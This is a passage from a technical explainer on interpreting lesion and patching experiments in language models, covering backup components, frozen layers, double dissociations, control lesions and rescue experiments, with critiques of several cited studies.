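| Patch any one component | +0.5 | A |
| Set any one component to zero | −0.5 | B |
| Set any two to zero | 0 | Tie |
| Set all three to zero | +0.5 | A |

Patching any one component flips the answer, but lesioning any one does not. A researcher who used only one of these methods might therefore call each component decisive or dispensable, depending on the method. The components are additive in the sense used for the four-layer example, because each lesion moves the score by 0.5 whatever happened to the others. Khemais attributes the disagreement between the methods to redundancy, but the components look redundant only because a single lesion's effect disappears when the researcher records the answer instead of the score.

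The lesion also makes a smaller change than the patch. Moving a component from −0.5 to 0 covers one third of the distance to its donor value of 1. On the dose axis, the patch is −1 and the lesion is +⅓. If the lesion replaced the component's value with the donor's, the two interventions would be identical.

Khemais defines the lesion as an edit to the model's weights, but this doesn't cause the disagreement. He proves that, for a single component, editing the output weights has the same effect on a given run as making the equivalent change to the output. The replacement value and the yes-or-no outcome are enough to produce the result.

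### Lesioning the backups together

To test for backups, a researcher can lesion the main component, look for later components whose direct effects have grown, and lesion those too. If the behaviour disappears only after the second lesion, the later components could support it without the main one. This search will miss some backups, because components can also affect the output through later layers.

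Testing every subset of heads quickly becomes impractical. Wang and colleagues' full account of the name task contained 26 attention heads, including the eight backups, which form over 67 million possible subsets. They sampled subsets instead, and compared how the proposed circuit and the whole model performed after losing the same heads. They found little difference when they removed random subsets or whole groups of similar heads. But when they added heads to the subset one at a time to maximise the difference, they found a gap of 3.09 between the logit differences of the circuit and the model, compared with a logit difference of 3.56 for the intact model, so their account was still missing something important even with the backups included.

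Larger lesions also cause more general damage, as Khan and colleagues' removal of 80 heads did. After enough rounds, the model will fail whether or not the last components removed were backups, so the experiment also needs to remove random sets of the same size for comparison and measure an unrelated ability. The backups may also have other functions in the intact model, as the name-moving heads do on ordinary text.

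### Freezing the later layers

An alternative is to lesion a layer while holding what every later layer writes at its value from the intact run. This prevents later layers from compensating and leaves only the direct effect. If the logit difference falls by 4 with the later layers frozen, but by only 1 when they can respond, their response has offset a loss of 3.

Freezing also hides the lesion's effect on later layers that depend on the lesioned one. In the question about the spider's legs, it would make the layer that writes "spider" look irrelevant. Searching for a capability with frozen lesions therefore favours layers that write the answer directly, which are often near the top.

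Comparing the frozen and ordinary results reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. One later layer may lose information it needs while another compensates. If the two changes cancel, the frozen and ordinary lesions give the same score even though both layers responded. Freezing only the suspected backups is more informative, but requires finding them first.

Rushing and Nanda also recommend freezing the normalisation and avoiding zero ablation, which changes the state's length the most. Freezing the normalisation exposes the part of a loss that rescaling would hide. But the resulting score no longer describes what the lesioned model would output, so the scores with and without freezing are both worth reporting.

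### Removing the signal gradually

Partial lesions can distinguish kinds of compensation that look identical when a write is completely removed. For a whole layer, the researcher can move its write from the run with the capability (A) towards the matched run without it (B):

$$w(k)=w^A+k\,(w^B-w^A)$$

At $k=0$ the write is normal, and at $k=1$ the patch is complete. Suppose the complete patch would lower the logit difference by 4 if later layers didn't respond. The table shows the net loss for two hypothetical models, one that always compensates for three quarters of the loss and one with a backup that starts to act only after half the signal is gone.

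| Share of the signal removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional compensation | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Backup that starts at 50% | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

A complete lesion gives a loss of 1 in both models, but their intermediate values differ. Each of these values comes from a single prompt's own score, so paired statements don't cancel each other out.

This approach needs well-matched runs, and it measures only the signal that differs between them. It also takes many more runs. Testing 81 later directions at five doses, for example, requires 405 measurements for each statement. If a backup starts at a different point on each prompt, averaging may also produce a smooth curve even though every individual curve bends sharply. Individual curves avoid this problem, but a single one is unreliable because of the variation Rushing and Nanda found between tokens.

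## When the behaviour is lost: why damage does not show where a capability is computed

Suppose that lesioning layer 20 stops a model from answering "Rome". This shows that the model couldn't give the answer without that layer's normal write. It doesn't show that layer 20 computes the answer, because a layer can be necessary for other reasons.

| What the layer does | Why the answer disappears without it |
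|---|---|
| Supplies an input | A later layer computes the answer from what this layer wrote, as with "spider" and "8" |
| Carries traffic | Its attention heads move information to the last position, whatever the information is about |
| Keeps activity in its normal range | Later layers have adapted to a large write that is much the same on every prompt |
| Supports all output | Without it, the model can't produce coherent text of any kind |

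### Locating damage and locating function

Neurologists faced the same problem when they studied brain damage. In the 1860s, Paul Broca linked the loss of speech to damage in the left frontal lobe. The English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson warned in 1874 that locating the damage that destroys speech is not the same as locating speech.

The psychologist Richard Gregory gave an engineering version of the argument in 1961. Removing a resistor from a radio may make the radio howl, but that doesn't mean the resistor's job is to suppress howling. The rest of the circuit produces the howl when the resistor is missing. Gregory argued that an experimenter can interpret the effect of removing a part only with some idea of how the whole machine works.

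Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this inference on a machine that engineers understand completely. In a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor found in early home computers, they disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The chip has 3,510 transistors, so if they tested every one, disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two of the games.

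The chip has no transistors dedicated to Donkey Kong, though someone who knew only these results might conclude that it does. Its transistors form general-purpose circuits such as adders, and a game may fail because it happens to use a particular circuit while starting up and the other games don't. Jonas and Kording expect that such findings wouldn't generalise to other games.

They also say the lesions would have been easier to interpret if they could have made the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation. Language models allow something close to this, because an experimenter can write two prompts that differ in only one step of the task.

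### Double dissociations

If a lesion impairs task A but spares task B, the two tasks *dissociate*. This is weak evidence that the damaged part is specific to A, because A may be harder. Suppose A needs 80% of some general capacity and B needs 40%. A lesion anywhere in the model that leaves 60% of that capacity will abolish A and spare B.

A *double dissociation* adds a second lesion that impairs B and spares A. A difference in difficulty can't explain this pattern, because if A were simply harder than B, a lesion that left too little capacity for B would also leave too little for A. Neuropsychologists have often gone further and inferred that A and B depend on separate modules.

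In 1993, David Plaut and Tim Shallice built a network that shows why the further step is unsafe. It read words by way of their meanings. A direct pathway led from the letters to an approximate meaning, and a clean-up pathway refined that into the exact one. Damage to the direct pathway impaired the reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to the clean-up pathway had the opposite effect. Yet both pathways processed every word, and the network had no separate module for either kind. Concrete words had richer meanings, so they relied more on clean-up. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) cites this network as an example of crossed deficits without separate modules.

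In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), Plaut examined the same network further and found that lesions of equal size in the same pathway could have quite different effects, depending on which connections they hit. An experimenter who lesions a model at random should therefore repeat the lesion with several random sets of neurons before comparing two tasks.

### What lesions can establish

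Despite these objections about how to interpret lesions, lesion evidence has advantages over other kinds. A probe can show that a state contains some information, but a lesion tests whether the model uses it.

Lesions are also useful for refuting claims about where a capability is computed. If layer 20 alone supplied a capability, a complete lesion of layer 20 would remove it. If the capability survives, the claim is wrong, unless the lesion was incomplete or later layers compensated.

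Gregory's objection weakens as we learn more about the machine. A mechanic who knows how an engine works can learn a great deal from its faults. Knowing the internal routes of their small model gave He and Wu this advantage.

The microprocessor experiment was also a severe test of lesioning because it recorded only whether each game started. Measuring which operations went wrong would have revealed more. Jonas and Kording accept that lesions to larger circuits, such as a whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, but they deny that this would explain how the machine works. A cautious conclusion from a lesion is that the behaviour, on the prompts tested, depends on the removed activity when it is replaced in that particular way.

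### Different layers, similar errors

If damage revealed what a layer computes, lesions to different layers should produce different errors. *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the errors reveal about the lesion. The study used LLaVA-Vicuna 13B, an image-describing model with a 40-layer language model. Each lesion multiplied some of the weights in one layer by random noise. Varying the layer, the share of its units affected and the strength of the noise produced 4,840 lesions. After each one, the model named 175 pictures, and a classifier sorted its answers into types such as correct, related word and invented word.

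Yang and colleagues then trained a second network to infer the lesion from the damaged model's answers. It identified the exact layer in 14.8% of new cases, compared with 2.5% by chance, and came within five layers in 77.6%. When they applied the predicted lesion to a fresh copy of the model, the errors closely matched the original errors in 81.4% of cases. Matches were about as common when the predicted layer was wrong as when it was right.

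A lesion's intensity mattered more than its location. In a separate set of lesions, the close-match rate was 79.9%. It fell to 62.8% when Yang and colleagues chose the layer at random, and to 42.4% when they kept the predicted layer but used the average intensity. Location still had some influence. The exact layer was easier to identify near the ends of the stack, with an accuracy of 36.1% for the first three layers, 19.5% for the last four and 12.3% for those between.

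Yang and colleagues describe many middle layers as nearly indistinguishable under equally intense lesions. They suggest that these layers are functionally redundant but acknowledge that their measurements may have missed real differences, and they tested only one model.

Similar errors are weak evidence for redundancy. In the four-layer example, losing any layer did the same damage in the serial model, not the redundant one, even though the serial model's layers could all have been doing different jobs. The lesions were also crude. Even the weakest noise would reverse the sign of about 16% of the weights it affected, which could send activity to later layers so abnormal that it hid differences between the layers' normal jobs. About one in eleven lesions altered 0% of the layer's units, so there was no damaged layer to identify.

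### Attention and MLP damage

Roll and colleagues compared damage to different parts of a layer. They zeroed between 25% and 100% of one weight matrix at a time, in each layer of five models with about a billion parameters. Another language model labelled 112,426 of the resulting texts for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language that can follow brain damage. The symptoms included unclear meaning, invented words and getting stuck on a phrase.

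At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of texts after MLP lesions and 56.8% after attention lesions. MLP lesions more often led to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention lesions produced relatively more problems with word form and fluency. The distance between the two symptom profiles was small but reliable, at 3.73 percentage points (95% interval 2.45 to 5.66), and rose to 8.05 points for lesions that removed the whole matrix.

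The difference remained when Roll and colleagues compared lesions that caused a similar number of symptoms, and when they replaced weights with their average instead of setting them to zero. This makes it unlikely that MLP lesions are simply more severe. But removing the same percentage of two matrices doesn't cause the same disturbance. In Llama 3.2-1B, each MLP matrix has about sixteen times as many weights as the matrix that computes attention keys. Roll and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't perfectly match the lesions' functional impact. They treat a symptom profile as the result of a stress test rather than a description of what the component normally does.

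Grammatical symptoms were most common after lesions to the lowest layers, and problems with word form and fluency peaked after lesions about 60% of the way up. Lesions beyond about 70% had almost no effect on symptoms, but the last layers could still matter. The measure detects visible breakdowns in language, and a model that fluently wrote "Paris" instead of "Rome" could show few symptoms or none. The lesions may also have been too small to expose what the late layers do. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damage to any single layer produced no detectable symptoms, but damage to several layers at once did.

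### Damage within and across domains

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports the most systematic search for double dissociations, covering 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. It divides the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different right answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16".

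To find the neurons that mattered for a task, they estimated the effect of patching each MLP neuron. If $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the neuron's values on the two prompts and $Y$ is the logit difference between the two answers, the estimate is

$$\text{score}_i=(z_i-z_i')\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial z_i}$$

A neuron scores highly if the answer is sensitive to its value and that value differs between the prompts. Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their values with those from the alternative prompt, and measured accuracy on every other task.

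| Domain the lesioned neurons came from | Accuracy lost on other tasks in that domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Over all pairs of tasks, the average loss was 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. The pattern holds in every direction, so one domain being harder than the rest can't explain it. Han and colleagues also read some of the lesioned models' output. After language lesions, the models' reasoning was largely sound but their grammar was faulty, whereas after physical-reasoning lesions they reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This check was informal, but it is evidence against general damage to the models' writing.

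Part of the contrast might come from how much each lesion changes the neurons' values. When arithmetic neurons are lesioned during a social task, their values are replaced with those from the alternative social prompt. If these neurons have almost the same values on both prompts, the lesion changes almost nothing, so accuracy can drop only slightly. Han and colleagues obtained similar results with zero and mean ablation, so the size of the change is unlikely to explain the whole contrast.

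Shared answer formats are another concern. Many of the formal tasks have numbers as answers, so neurons that raise the scores of number tokens would matter for many of them and would look like part of a reasoning module, even if they only helped to write the output. Han and colleagues controlled for similarity in the meaning of the prompts, but that does not address similarity in the format of the answers.

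For a study of layers, the most important finding may be that the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers. Only the language neurons also had a strong presence in the early layers. Lesioning a whole middle-to-late layer would therefore damage several domains at once. A layer sweep could make these layers look general-purpose, even though different neurons within them served different tasks.

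### Layers named after brain regions

Assigning a specific function to a layer requires tests that can distinguish that function from others. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (Wietrzykowski, 2026) compares layers 1 and 2 of the 30-layer model SmolLM2-135M to a brainstem, layers 8 to 11 to a cortical core for "deep reasoning", and several layers near the top to a motor cortex. It also calls layer 11 the model's "brain".

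These labels are based mainly on the model's *perplexity* on ten sentences. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a value of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. The intact model's perplexity was 22.6. Wietrzykowski replaced each layer's weights with the average of its neighbours' weights, and for layer 11 this raised perplexity by 63,419%, to about 14,000.

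A model with a perplexity of 14,000 can hardly predict text. Layer 11 may well be necessary for every kind of output from this model, but Wietrzykowski didn't test the lesioned model on any reasoning tasks. The result would be the same if the layer supported spelling, grammar or the normal scale of the residual stream.

The replacement is also less neutral than it sounds. Wietrzykowski found that the change in weights from one layer to the next has a correlation of about −0.50 with the following change, and interprets this as a wave running through the layers. But completely unrelated layers would give the same figure. If the corresponding weights in successive layers, $W_\ell$, are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, then

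$$\mathrm{corr}\big(W_{\ell+1}-W_\ell,\;W_{\ell+2}-W_{\ell+1}\big)=\frac{-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2}=-\frac12$$

because $W_{\ell+1}$ appears in both differences with opposite signs. The finding therefore suggests that the weights of neighbouring layers have little in common, position by position. Averaging them is more likely to produce a scrambled layer than one halfway between its neighbours. The lesion measures how badly the model tolerates a scrambled layer at that depth, which is a different matter from what the original layer did.

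The most serious problem is that the results list layers 0 and 29, the two ends of the stack, as "redundant", with a change of 0.0%. Each has only one neighbour, so the average isn't defined for them, and the zeros probably mean that no lesion took place. When Wietrzykowski added noise to layer 29, perplexity rose to 1,289, the second-highest value among the 13 layers tested this way. A reader interested in the final readout would wrongly conclude from the lesion table that the last layer is dispensable, when it is among the most fragile.

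The two methods also give different results elsewhere. Averaging the weights of layer 27 more than doubled perplexity, while noise raised it only to 27.7. Noise in layers 14 and 17 lowered perplexity, to 19.4 and 18.5 respectively. Wietrzykowski calls these "anti-layers" that harm the model, but ten sentences are too few to support that conclusion.

### Locating a fact and editing it

A claim about where a model stores something is more convincing if it predicts where a new intervention will work. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers of a model to edit. Their editing method, ROME, changes one MLP's output weights to alter a fact the model outputs, such as which city the Space Needle is in. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing identified the best layers to edit.

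For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and how well ROME could rewrite the fact at those layers. If editing works best where a fact is stored, a layer with a large tracing effect for a particular fact should also be a good place to edit it. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. Most other layers showed almost no correlation. The layer edited explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

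These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. ROME probably failed at the last layer because it makes its change at the subject's last token, whose state after that layer can't affect the answer.

But the conclusion doesn't depend on ROME alone. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing procedures and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Locating facts with a lesion, by setting activity to zero, led to the same conclusion.

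The clearest exception was a task designed to resemble causal tracing. It added noise to the subject and edited the model to give the right answer anyway. Tracing effects helped predict success on this task, but they added only about 3 points.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where the model's activity carries a fact during a run, and editing shows where a change to the weights can override it. An edit at one layer may outweigh information that several other layers contribute, so a successful edit at layer 6 isn't evidence that layer 6 normally stores the fact.

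### What the later layers contribute

Damage to a late layer can spoil an answer without affecting much of the computation that led to it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, separated these effects in Llama 3.1 70B, using worded arithmetic problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the write of each later layer changed. If $w_\ell$ is a later layer's normal write and $\bar w_\ell$ its write after the skip, the relative change is

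$$\frac{\lVert w_\ell-\bar w_\ell\rVert}{\lVert w_\ell\rVert}$$

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers' writes much more than skipping one in the second half. Yet the second-half layers were just as important for predicting the current token. In the terms of the four-layer example, the second half looks closer to additive than serial, since each layer adjusts the output but depends little on the adjustments before it.

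Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers only at earlier positions and looked at the effect on later positions. Skipping second-half layers made very little difference, apart from a few at the very top. Some decline in the effect with depth is inevitable, because in an 80-layer model, for example, what layer 70 writes at one position can reach later positions only through attention in layers 71 to 80. That would cause a gradual decline, but they found a sharp drop near the middle. The logit lens began to agree with the model's final prediction at about the same depth. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the current token and doesn't produce intermediate results for later use.

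If this is right, a large loss from lesioning layer 70 would be weak evidence that the capability is computed there. The loss could equally come from damage to the last stages of turning a nearly finished result into probabilities. The same idea could also explain why late lesions caused so few symptoms in Roll and colleagues' models, since probabilities can change a lot before text breaks down. The comparison is loose, because those models were far smaller and each lesion affected only one matrix.

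The evidence for refinement is also limited. The measure depends on the length of the change, not its meaning, so if changing "spider" to "ant" altered only a small part of a later layer's write, the relative change would be small even though the answer went from 8 to 6. Most of the experiments used ten problems. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that harder problems or questions with more steps shifted work into higher layers, but in Gurnee and colleagues' arithmetic example, Claude Opus 4.5 carries out successive steps in the top third of its layers. The two studies used different models and methods, so the work done in the second half of the layers may vary between models.

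### Control lesions

Each of the mistakes described above has a control that can expose it.

| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Lesion random layers, neurons or directions | Taking an effect that any lesion would have for one specific to the target |
| Match the size of the disturbance | Comparing a large lesion with a small one |
| Test unrelated tasks | Mistaking broad damage for the loss of one capability |
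| Measure fluency on ordinary text | Crediting a layer with a capability when the model can no longer write at all |
| Look for a double dissociation | Mistaking a difficult task for a separate one |
| Restore the removed activity | Blaming missing content for a side effect of the lesion |

Random directions are a weaker control than they seem unless the experimenter also matches their size. Deleting a direction $v$ changes a state $h$ by the length of its projection, $|h\cdot v|$. For a random direction in a stream with $d$ dimensions, the typical value is

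$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,(h\cdot v)^2}=\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt d}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, this is about 1.6% of the state's length. If the direction under study accounts for 20%, deleting it disturbs the state nearly thirteen times as much as the control does. A fairer control subtracts a random vector as long as the deleted part. For whole layers, the experimenter can adjust the strength of each lesion until all of them raise the loss on ordinary text by the same amount, and then compare the losses on the task.

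Unrelated tasks should be about as difficult as the main task and require the same kind of answer. Many of the tasks spared in Gurnee and colleagues' workspace lesions did not meet this condition.

A double dissociation can also test a claim about the final readout. In the model trained to answer in capital letters, an experimenter could score separately whether the answer names the right city and whether it is in capital letters. If the top two layers only supply the capital letters, lesioning them should change "ROME" to "Rome". Lesioning a lower layer that retrieves the city should produce a wrong answer in capital letters, such as "PARIS". Finding both results would show that the two lesions impair different parts of the behaviour, although, as in Plaut and Shallice's network, it wouldn't prove that the model has two separate modules.

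### Rescue

In biology, a rescue experiment restores what the experimenter removed and checks whether the function returns. The simplest version is useless in a language model. If an experimenter sets layer 20's write to zero and then restores it, the model is intact again, so the behaviour must return regardless of what the layer does.

Restoring only part of the write is more informative. Suppose lesioning layer 20 lowers accuracy from 90% to 10%. The experimenter can first add back the layer's average write, which is the same for every prompt, and then also add back the part of the original write along a direction thought to encode the landmark. The table shows three possible outcomes in idealised form.

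| What the experimenter adds back | Layer only keeps activity in range | Direction carries what the task needs | Other content is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Average write | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Average write plus the landmark direction | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Whole write | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the average write restores the behaviour, the model didn't need anything layer 20 computed from the particular prompt. As with mean ablation, the average should come from runs without the capability. If the landmark direction is also necessary, a random vector of the same length should not restore the behaviour.

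A researcher can also leave layer 20 damaged and restore a later layer's write. If the answer returns when layer 30 writes what it wrote in the intact run, layer 20 may have mattered because it supplied layer 30 with an input. Like other write patches, this one can't show which of the two layers performed the decisive computation.

Adding a write from a different prompt can show what a late layer supplies. In the model trained to answer in capital letters, the experimenter could lesion the top two layers on the Colosseum prompt, which changes the answer to "Rome", and then add the writes those layers produced for the Eiffel Tower. If the writes raise the scores of words in capital letters generally, the answer should become "ROME". If they raise the score of "PARIS" in particular, the model will answer "PARIS" or stay with "Rome".
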